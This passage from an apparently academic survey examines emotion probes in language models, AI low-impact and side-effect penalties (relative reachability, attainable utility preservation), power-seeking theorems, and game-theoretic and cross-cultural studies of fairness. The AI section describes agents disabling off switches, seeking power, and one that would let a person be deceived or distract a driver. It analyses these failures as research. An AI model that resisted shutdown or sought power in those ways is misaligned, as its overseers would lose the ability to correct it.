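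This agreement between two companies' models is evidence that valence is easy to learn from human text. As with colour, it is not evidence that the models formed the concept independently, since humans wrote the text. Hollowell found some of the structure even in the fixed list of numbers that Gemma starts from for each word, before it uses any context. Valence in those numbers correlated with human ratings at 0.48.

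*World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged fixed word vectors, which assign the same numbers to a word wherever it appears, over each story. This method picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. The stories did not name the emotion, but they contained many words associated with it. Reading an emotion off a model's activations is therefore little evidence that the model represents more than word associations. The painkiller test is better evidence, since it is not obvious how an average of word vectors could indicate which doses are dangerous.

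*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises another objection, that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually produce it. Stories about desperate people tend to involve debts, deadlines and eviction notices, so the "desperate" vector might represent those circumstances rather than the feeling. A story about a tenant who was delighted to be evicted would help to separate the two. Humans can make this distinction. In the last study in *True Happiness*, participants expected poor people to be unhappy, but largely stopped expecting this once they knew how those people felt.

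## Low impact: whether side effects can be measured without human values

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over how to teach a machine the concept of happiness. Other researchers hoped to avoid having to teach machines such concepts. A machine that did its task and changed little else might be safe even without any information about what humans value, because it would leave most of what they care about unchanged. It would need only the concept of low impact, which seems to concern physical change rather than people.

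*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses ordinary goals to show why this was attractive. Filtering spam from an email account is a harmless goal for a weak machine, but a very powerful one might achieve it by shutting down the internet. A machine told to cure a patient's cancer could do so by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Its designers could forbid it to kill anyone, imprison anyone or make people unhappy, but the list of prohibitions would have to grow with the machine's power.

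Yudkowsky's example is a machine that must cure a patient's cancer without important side effects. If the cure raises her thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this probably matters very little, but she may mind a great deal if it raises her serotonin by 5% and this alters her mood. The machine can't work out from biology alone which change is important, so "important side effect" and "bad side effect" are value-laden and, on his view, need long descriptions, as "poison" does.

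Yudkowsky suggested asking the machine for few side effects of any kind. "Any impact" includes everything people care about and much that they don't, and he thought this category might have a simple core, whereas "bad impact" has none. Similarly, it takes less information to specify a library of all possible books than a library that holds one particular book. The machine would keep its total impact as small as it could and ask a person about whatever remained, such as the extra serotonin. If he is right, a mind could form the concept of low impact without meeting humans, and engineers could explain it to a machine without first explaining human values.

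### Comparing the world with and without the machine

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the machine a score with two parts:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R is the size of the machine's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. u has an upper limit, so that no success could make up for an enormous R. To calculate R, the machine compares the future it predicts if someone has turned it on (X) with the future it predicts if it stays off (¬X). The signal that starts the machine could pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, which would make ¬X a real possibility.

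Taken literally, any such comparison shows a vast difference. A running machine moves some particles that would otherwise have stayed where they were, and the disturbance spreads until even the weather is different. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that they really wanted no *important* impact, a word Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid. It hardly matters if the atoms that make up the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but it matters a great deal if the machine eliminates all humans.

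Their first solution was to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete list of values for these quantities, then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists. The formula compares probabilities, so it ignores effects that nobody could have predicted. Suppose the machine makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed who governs, but the machine could not have foreseen this, so the probabilities hardly differ and the impact counts as low.

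One way to measure a machine's impact is to track a long list of quantities, such as the brightness of the night at the South Pole, which few people care about for its own sake. The idea is that a machine could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. This measure uses very little information about human values, but somebody still has to choose the list. The list must leave out the machine's own electricity consumption, for example, because turning the machine on always changes it. A list made up only of pressures, brightnesses and prices would not show a change in one patient's serotonin.

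Another of their measures is how much difference the machine makes to the satisfaction of many different sets of preferences. They suggested that these sets should probably include whatever humans might really care about, plus many others as a precaution. A third measure is based on how much evidence someone would need, years later, to work out that the machine had been on. The less evidence needed, the larger the impact. By this standard, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace had very little impact.

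All these measures make it hard to get any work out of the machine. Its operators could start with a μ so high that it does nothing, then lower μ until it acts, but there may be no safe setting between doing nothing and doing something dangerous. Even the news that the machine had done something might affect economic policy and later AI research. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's remedies is to split a task between two machines. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One machine, Alice, calculates the laser's horizontal aim, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical. Each considers only cases where the other is off. The laser would miss in those cases anyway, so neither machine predicts that its answer will change much. When both are on, the laser deflects the asteroid. The method works only because the designers decided in advance which large effect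 they wanted.

### Which states remain reachable

A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room has done something irreversible, but so has a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that would discourage the first and allow the second. They subtracted it from the machine's reward, so that it would outweigh the few seconds saved by walking into the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. They called their measure of impact relative reachability:

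d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the machine could ever get from s to x, and 0 if it could not. The penalty is then the share of all states that are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state.

For example, suppose a room contains a box, a vase and a speck of dust. The machine can push the box back and forth between two places. It can also break the vase or crush the speck, but it cannot repair either. Each object has two conditions, so the room has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, all reachable at the start. Pushing the box carries no penalty, because the machine can push it back. After breaking the vase, the machine can reach only the 4 states with a broken vase, so the penalty is 4/8. Crushing the speck also leaves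 4 reachable states, so it carries the same penalty.

Hardly anyone would consider these two losses equal. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people often value access to some states much more than others, and proposed giving each state a weight. Suppose the 4 states with an intact vase get a weight of 0.24 each and the other 4 get 0.01 each, so that the weights add up to 1. Breaking the vase then causes a loss of 0.96. But crushing the speck still causes a loss of 0.50, because the speck is intact in half of the heavily weighted states.

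To make the penalty for crushing the speck small, someone would have to move the weight to states in which the speck is already crushed, or leave specks out of the description of the room. Without the speck there are only 4 states, so breaking the vase carries a penalty of 2/4 and crushing the speck carries none. Both changes require knowing that people care about vases and not about dust. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a machine could learn the weights from human feedback. A mind that had never met humans could understand the formula but would have no reason to choose our weights.

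Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. When the baseline was the starting state, the machine took the sushi off the belt to stop the human from eating it, which would have been irreversible. Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the machine had never acted. In a second gridworld, the machine earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have fallen off the belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty led the machine to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the machine had never acted.

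A third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoided both mistakes. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the machine is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. The machine also predicts what would happen if it did nothing from then on, to catch delayed effects such as those of putting a vase on a moving belt. Relative reachability did well with this baseline in every world where the researchers tested the two together, including one where the machine had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

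### Preserving the ability to reach goals

A closely related measure, attainable utility preservation, considers which goals an agent can pursue instead of which states it can reach. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) imagined a factory robot whose designers had specified its goal incorrectly. If the robot broke expensive equipment before they noticed the mistake, correcting the goal would not undo the damage. But broken equipment hinders almost any goal someone might have in a factory. Turner and his colleagues therefore hoped that a robot that preserved its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals would also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, without knowing what that was.

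Their robot receives the usual reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, minus a penalty based on a set of auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Total reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. In a made-up example, a robot could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 5 on another if it waits, but only 4 and 5 if it breaks a machine tool. The penalty is 6, which is 6/15 = 0.4 of what it could have earned by waiting. If λ is 0.67, breaking the tool takes about 0.27 off a reward of 1.

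The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, mainly to deter the robot from disabling its off switch. If the robot expects someone to turn it off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in five gridworlds, each with a different unwanted side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a human, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human.

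| Penalty | Baseline | Changes penalised | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Crate, human, off switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Losses | Off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Gains and losses | Off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility | Inaction from the start | Gains and losses | Vase |
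| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Off switch |

The robot in the third row had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error without a model failed the off-switch test. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world. The researchers would have expected to need an enormous number if the ability to reach one goal had little to do with the ability to reach another, because one of the goals would then have had to resemble "don't have side effects" by chance.

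However, random goals do not solve the problem of the vase and the speck. If each auxiliary goal assigns a random reward to each of the 8 states, swapping the vase and the speck does not change the calculation, so the two losses receive the same penalty on average.

Researchers then moved to larger worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Agents trained only to do their tasks did them well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli added the attainable utility penalty with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress images of the game into one number, then used that number as the reward for that goal.

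On four tasks, the penalised agent caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as an otherwise similar agent without the penalty. The last task was the hardest because new cells kept appearing at random, yet the penalised agent also earned 11% more reward on it. An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting condition, caused fewer side effects on two of the simpler tasks, but it earned less reward on every task and usually none on the last.

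This is good evidence that a penalty without any information about what people value can protect something they have chosen to value, in this case green cells. The score for side effects measured only how much the agent disturbed these cells, and the agent never saw the score. Green patterns are fragile, and the researchers think that destroying them makes many different goals harder to reach. They did not test whether the agent would spare something just as fragile that nobody cared about, such as the speck, and a penalty of this kind gives the agent no reason to treat the two differently. They also could not fully explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, when more had helped in the earlier gridworlds.

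### Impact on particular agents and on almost any agent

Turner came to think that talk of vases had misled researchers, himself included. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he argued that they should have asked why events seem important to people instead of how different two states of the world are. Losing one's keys, getting locked in a room, or swallowing a pill that makes one think murder is acceptable changes the physical world very little, yet each seems important. On his account, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well she can get what she wants.

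He distinguished value impact, which matters to agents with particular values, from objective impact, which changes the ability of almost any agent to reach its goals. The torture of people far away has value impact, because it is terrible news to anyone who cares about humans but makes no difference to a creature that wants only to hoard pebbles. A meteor about to hit the Earth has objective impact. Pebble hoarders who live there have as much reason to worry as everyone else, since dying would stop them from hoarding pebbles.

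Objective impact is the best candidate for a concept of impact that other minds would share. Any creature that makes plans benefits from noticing when it or a rival is about to lose limbs, tools or freedom to move. It could form such a concept without contact with humans. Turner hoped for a definition that humans, aliens and even intelligent patterns in the Game of Life could agree on.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made a related idea precise. They defined an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to reach goals from there:

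POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent could earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over randomly chosen goals. Suppose each goal gives every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent has to take whatever reward the state gives, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, it will choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

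These numbers depend on the distribution from which the goals are drawn. If every goal rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the most power. But Turner, Smith and colleagues also proved a result that depends less on this choice. When the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power for most distributions of goals. Minds with very different goals should therefore mostly agree that being dead or locked up leaves an agent with less power than being alive and free.

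The boundary between the two kinds of impact is less clear. One of Turner's readers had found getting into a doctoral programme at Berkeley momentous. It helped him study what he wanted and live near his friends, but would have done little for most other agents. Another reader asked where to draw the line if an event affects half of all agents, or a tenth. Turner replied that natural events tend to affect either very few agents or very many, so he saw no need for an exact line. This seems right about meteors, but many ordinary events, such as a change in a town's bus timetable, lie in between.

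More seriously, a measure of objective impact would miss much of what people mean by a side effect. A broken vase, like a crushed speck, barely affects anyone's general ability to reach goals. In the cancer case, a rise in serotonin might count if it left the patient unable to carry out her plans. If it only made her feel unlike herself, the measure might register almost nothing, although she might consider it the worst effect of the treatment. Turner accepted much of this because he was trying to prevent catastrophes.

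### Baselines, descriptions and goals

Even a measure intended only for catastrophes requires several choices, which other minds might make differently. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals and still found low impact hard to formalise.

The baseline is one such choice. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a machine driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the machine isn't penalized for it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a machine can't identify that as normal without information about driving. A comment on Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes a similar point about off switches. A switch may be a supervisor's way of stopping the machine, or an obstacle that turns it off by accident. A supervised machine should leave the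 supervisor's switch alone and remove the obstacle, but the gridworld gives it no way to tell them apart.

Undoing side effects raises the same difficulty. In one online discussion, two people imagined a machine that had turned much of the Earth into diamond mines and upset the atmosphere. One thought the low-impact course was then to repair the damage. The other agreed that the machine should restore the nitrogen in the air, but asked why it should not also restore people's brains to their state before they learned of the machine. Both changes would return the world to its earlier condition, and only human values explain why altering people's brains would be an assault rather than a repair.

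*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge a machine against what would happen if it always left the decision to a human. This baseline avoids the need to define "doing nothing", but a mind on another planet would have no human to compare itself with.

The description of the world matters just as much. Suppose the machine's description in the earlier example includes ten specks of dust instead of one. The room then has 4,096 states. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 1/2, but wiping the floor and crushing all ten specks leaves only 4 states, so the penalty is more than 0.99. Wiping the floor would count as nearly twice as bad as breaking the vase. Turner's answer was that almost any description will do if it can represent what you care about. This is reasonable advice, but an engineer can follow it only if she knows what people care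 about. If natural abstractions exist, they would help to limit the possible descriptions, but they may not exclude the dust, because vases and specks of dust both seem to be ordinary objects that any careful observer would distinguish.

In a comment on Turner's essay, Wentworth raised the problem that people's wishes concern things in their own models of the world, and some of these things may not exist. A man who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. If the machine preserves his ability to *believe* that the ghosts are happy, it has a reason to let others deceive him. If it tries to preserve his ability to *make* them happy, there is nothing to preserve. Turner agreed and added the case of a driver who is about to notice that he is heading for a cliff. A machine that tries to keep up the driver's estimate of his own prospects should distract him.

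*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects only the agent's own options. Suppose a robot that climbs stairs easily takes a building's lift apart for its motor. The robot can still reach every floor, but a resident in a wheelchair can't leave her flat. To prevent this, the robot would have to represent what the resident can do and what she might want to do. The paper therefore lets the machine pursue its own objective only within a constraint based on the person affected.

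Other recent work has also moved away from arbitrary goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded a machine for remaining able to do tasks that someone might give it later, and suggested learning from people which tasks to expect. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) imagines how valuable various states would be, compares each action with doing nothing, and is penalized only when the action makes things worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with any scoring function the designers choose. It also adjusts λ as the machine runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Such a system can be much more practical, but whoever supplies the scoring function decides what counts as a violation.

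### Whether a measure can be value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who has worked with Turner, thinks these difficulties have a common cause. He doubts that any impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (letting the machine still do worthwhile things) all at once. Any two are fairly easy to combine. For example, a machine that never acts is safe, and building it requires no knowledge of human values. Turner and colleagues saw something similar in SafeLife, where their agent eventually stopped moving altogether as they increased λ.

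Shah argues that what counts as a catastrophe depends on what people value. If humans had cared above all about being better than machines at board games, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would have been a catastrophe. An impact measure that didn't depend on human values would have to forbid AlphaGo both in that world and in ours, or allow it in both.

Turner replied that people can recover from a defeat at Go, and that human goals are not the kind that a single defeat would ruin forever. Someone then suggested a goal that does seem to be of this kind, which is never to cause extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. A machine might run such a simulation internally without affecting anyone's options. Turner conceded that his measure would not prevent this, but considered it a separate problem.

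He also thought it was much too early to give up, because he had been working on the measure for only two months and others could improve it. Shah answered that his claim was about all possible measures, not just Turner's, but admitted he had not proved it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna how a side effect such as deliberately steering a hurricane into a city differs from other changes to the weather, except that people care about it. Krakovna said she largely agreed with Shah, and that a measure probably could not be both useful and independent of values.

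Shah's claim is convincing for ordinary side effects. The vase and the speck differ only in how much people care about them, so no value-free measure can protect the vase and ignore the speck. The claim is less certain for catastrophes that would leave almost everyone dead or powerless, because these matter to agents with nearly any goals. A value-free measure might rule them out and still let a machine do useful work, but experiments so far have all taken place in small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that existing measures require the machine to observe the state of its world, which it cannot do fully in open-ended surroundings.

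Writing down human values instead may be no easier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable machine will cause a catastrophe by maximising a stand-in for human values, unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about them. With less information, the machine can still improve on the present state of affairs if its designers limit its capabilities enough. This result gives some support to the original motive for low impact, but limiting a machine's capabilities doesn't require the machine to have a concept of impact.

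Turner also replied to Shah that his measure partly reflects human values without containing any. A robot that someone turns off can no longer pursue its auxiliary goals, so anything that makes people more likely to turn it off counts as a large impact. If the robot predicts that its owner will reach for the switch when it breaks a vase, but not when it crushes a speck of dust, it has a reason to treat the two differently. That reason depends only on how the robot expects her to react to things she notices. If it could break a vase without her ever finding out, the measure would count that as no larger an impact than crushing the speck.

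## Fairness: what other social species would arrive at

Turner's robot takes its owner's wishes into account only because she can turn it off. Members of a social species depend on each other for much more, including food, defence and help with their young, so each has reason to care how the others expect to be treated. If other social species face much the same problems of living together as we do, they might form a concept of fairness like ours without meeting us.

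Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874) that social life would give other animals a conscience, though not necessarily our morality. He reasoned that a desire such as hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall once it has passed, while social instincts are always present. An animal clever enough to think back over its actions would therefore feel dissatisfied whenever it had followed a passing desire at its companions' expense. Once it had language, its community's opinion would strengthen the feeling.

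What such a conscience demanded would depend on the animal. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. A thinking bee would still feel that it ought to have followed one impulse and not another. Its "ought" would therefore play the same part in deciding what to do as ours (its normative role), but would apply to very different acts (its extension). Philosophers use the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment to ask whether two such words would mean the same thing.

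The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to the population problem. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community. This answer leaves room for some convergence, since bees and humans could agree that individuals should serve the community but disagree about nearly every act this requires.

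Honeybees and humans share some of the same problems. A honeybee worker can lay her own eggs instead of helping to raise the queen's, and a colony would suffer if many workers did so. In 1989, Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that workers remove most of the eggs that other workers lay. Humans also act against group members who benefit from the common effort without contributing, though usually by other means.

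### Dividing a cake

Any two creatures that obtain something together have to divide it, whatever their instincts are. Brian Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, imagines two people who are equally entitled to a cake. Each writes down the share she wants without knowing the other's answer. If the two shares add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. Otherwise, each gets the share she wrote down. In an experiment he cites, every pair of people who divided a dollar split it equally.

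Self-interest alone doesn't explain this result. If one player claims two thirds, the other's best claim is one third, and neither gains by changing her claim. The same is true of any two claims that add up to the whole. Skyrms therefore asked what would happen if a large population played the game repeatedly and the more successful strategies spread, because successful players had more offspring or because others imitated them.

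In a simple version there are three strategies: demand 1/3, demand 1/2 and demand 2/3. Let x, y and z be the shares of the population that use each of them, in that order. If players meet at random, their average earnings are:

| Demand | Partners who leave enough | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Everyone | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Those who demand 1/3 or 1/2 | (x + y)/2 |
| 2/3 | Those who demand 1/3 | 2x/3 |

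In each generation, a strategy's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its earnings and divided by the population's average earnings.

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands 1/3 gets only 1/3, and one who demands 2/3 gets nothing, so neither strategy can spread. Demanding half is the only single strategy that is stable in this way.

However, a population can also settle into a mixture. Suppose half its members are modest and demand 1/3 of the cake, while the other half are greedy and demand 2/3. The modest always get 1/3. The greedy get 2/3 when they meet a modest partner, which happens half the time, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only with modest partners and averages 1/4, so her strategy dies out. The proportions are stable because if the greedy became more numerous, they would meet each other more often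 and earn less than the modest. This population wastes a third of its cake, since two greedy players destroy all of it and two modest players leave a third unclaimed.

The outcome depends on the population's initial mix of strategies. If the three strategies are equally common, the greedy earn 0.22 and the others 0.33. In the next generation there are fewer greedy players, so those who demand half earn 0.375 and begin to take over. But if only 10% of the population demands half and the rest is evenly divided between the other two strategies, those who demand half earn 0.275, less than either of the other groups, and they disappear.

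In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated a finer-grained version of the game in which players divide ten dimes. They started 100,000 populations with random proportions of each strategy, and 62,209 ended with everyone demanding half. Another 27,469 became mixtures of players who demanded four dimes and players who demanded six, and most of the rest became mixtures of three and seven. With larger or smaller units of money, 57% to 63% of populations reached equal division.

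Equal division is therefore more likely than not in this model, but far from certain. The economist Peyton Young showed that if players occasionally try a random strategy, a population will in the very long run spend nearly all its time at equal division. Alexander and Skyrms found this explanation unsatisfying. In a population of 10,000 stuck in the four–six mixture, 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to try five at the same time to tip the population towards equality.

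### Who meets whom

The results change greatly if players bargain with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played against the eight around her and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than she had. More than 99.5% of populations reached equal division, in about 16 generations on average. When the researchers kept the copying rule but gave players new random "neighbours" in each generation, the figure fell to between 68% and 70%, so the fixed neighbourhoods made the difference.

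Equality spreads outward from a patch of players who demand five. Players just inside the patch have eight neighbours who also demand five, so they earn 8 × 5 = 40. A player just outside who demands six gets nothing from her three neighbours who demand five, so she can earn at most 5 × 6 = 30. Players at the edge of the patch therefore have no reason to copy her, and players on her side begin to demand five.

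Skyrms had obtained a similar effect without a grid by assuming that players are somewhat more likely than chance to meet their own kind:

P(a player meets her own kind) = p + e(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the population that uses her strategy, and e is the correlation, from 0 when meetings are random to 1 when players meet only their own kind. With e at 0.2 or more, the mixture of modest and greedy players almost never survives. At 0.2, the greedy meet each other more often than they would at random, so they earn as much as the modest only if 62.5% of the mixture is modest. A newcomer who demands half meets her own kind a fifth of the time and a modest partner half the time. She gets her half in 70% of her meetings and averages 0.35, more than the 1/3 that everyone else earns.

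D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, questioned whether all three kinds of player would behave like this. Players who demand half benefit from finding each other, but the modest earn the same whomever they meet, and the greedy do best by avoiding each other. If only those who demand half seek out their own kind, the mixture of half modest and half greedy players returns. The newcomer then gets her half in 60% of her meetings and averages 0.30, which is too little for her strategy to spread. The mixture reappeared in their simulations under this assumption, and about 67% more starting points led to it when the greedy also avoided each other to the same degree.

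The realistic assumption depends on the species. D'Arms and colleagues accept that players will tend to meet others with the same strategy where the young learn by copying their elders and then deal mostly with those they grew up among. Equal division is therefore a better prediction for creatures that live and learn in stable neighbourhoods than for creatures that shrewdly choose their partners from a large group. D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that a tendency to demand half amounts to a concept of justice, since the equations would apply just as well to creatures that could not think.

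The model also assumes that players cannot tell different groups apart. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) describes what happens when they can. Suppose a population consists of greens and yellows who differ only in colour, and players divide ten units by demanding three, five or seven. Yellows may come to demand seven when they meet greens, who demand only three in return. A green who demanded five from a yellow would then get nothing, so no green can improve her position alone. Unlike the mixture of modest and greedy players in a single population, this arrangement wastes nothing, because a high demand always meets a low one. Equal division therefore loses the main advantage that helped it spread.

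In an early model of this kind, by Robert Axtell and colleagues, two groups most often ended up dealing fairly with each other, but one group regularly ended up taking more. O'Connor reports that unfair outcomes are highly likely under many reasonable conditions. Since all known human societies use categories such as gender and age to coordinate behaviour, she thinks we should not expect the norms that emerge this way to be fair.

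A species with castes, like honeybees, would have even more obvious categories to use when dividing things. Its members might agree on who should get what, and object when someone took more than her due, without thinking the shares should be equal. The models make it plausible that creatures who bargain will form shared expectations about division, but they support equal division mainly when nothing distinguishes the parties.

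### Offers and rules in human societies

Experiments with the ultimatum game show how much such expectations vary among humans. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. But people in laboratory experiments frequently offer half and reject low offers (Barrett, Eells and colleagues, *Models and Reality*, 1999).

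Most of those people were students in industrial countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reported results from 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

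Offers were generally higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, whereas Machiguenga families mostly produce their own food. No society behaved as pure self-interest predicts, so some concern with how others divide things may be common to all humans. But a visitor who knew only that humans have norms of division could not have predicted whether a typical offer would be a quarter or more than half.

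Children's objections to unequal divisions also differ between cultures. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) let children in seven societies accept or reject divisions of sweets between themselves and another child. In all seven, children came to reject getting less. Older children also rejected getting *more*, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda.

Fairness is only one solution to the problems of living together, so other researchers have looked for agreement on a wider set of norms. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory and biology to derive seven kinds of behaviour that the theory predicts every society will consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors,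 dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly to show dominance.

This agreement is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about fairness than about the other six behaviours, because judgements about fair division appeared in only a minority of the societies. The anthropologists may not have recorded them, or people may have settled most disputes by rank, ownership or kinship. We also can't infer from approval of all seven behaviours which should take priority when they conflict, as when a man must choose between helping his brother and dividing something fairly with a stranger. Much of the disagreement between societies is about such priorities.

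The study also looked only for behaviours the theory had already identified. It therefore could not show how much of morality consists of rules that have little to do with cooperation, such as those about food, sex or the treatment of the dead. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt treat purity as a separate moral concern. Because all 60 societies were human, their agreement might reflect either problems that any social creature would face or a psychology that only humans have.

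### Unequal rewards in other animals

Other animals could help to separate these explanations. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* describes a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal with pairs of capuchin monkeys in adjacent cages. Each monkey could trade a token with a researcher for food. When one monkey received a grape and the other was offered only a piece of cucumber, the second monkey sometimes refused to hand over its token or rejected the food. Researchers later reported aversion to inequity in chimpanzees, macaques, tamarins and dogs.

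The capuchins' apparent protest against unfairness has simpler explanations. *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* discusses one of them, frustration. A monkey that has come to hope for a grape may refuse cucumber even if no other monkey is involved. Researchers can test for this by placing the grape in an empty cage. If the monkey still refuses the cucumber, its refusal is no evidence that it compares itself with others.

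Other species have given mixed results. Kea, large New Zealand parrots, showed no aversion to inequity, and *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* reports the same for other parrots. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) concludes that dogs react badly to getting nothing when a partner gets a reward, but not to getting a worse reward than the partner. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of experiments in which animals could accept or reject what they were offered, and found no evidence of inequity aversion. Animals might still show it in other kinds of experiment, but the capuchin study is no longer good evidence that they share this part of the human sense of fairness.

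Even the original result would have shown only that capuchins object to getting less than another monkey. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber increases the inequality, since the other monkey keeps its grape. The result did not depend on any capuchin refusing a grape because its neighbour had only cucumber, as some older children refuse sweets when another child would get fewer.

These findings don't rule out convergence among species that cooperate as humans do. *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs* says inequity aversion is thought to help humans sustain cooperation with non-relatives by making them punish those who take too much. An animal that cooperates mostly with relatives, or with the same one or two partners, might gain little from it. But if fairness develops only in species that cooperate widely with non-relatives, humans may be the only well-studied example,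 and one example can't show whether others would develop it too.

### Whether evolution could have given us other values

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street used the possibility of differently evolved values to argue against realism, by which she meant the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. We think we have reason to care for our children largely because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, males might think they had strong reason to kill another male's offspring. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care far more about the community and less about ourselves.

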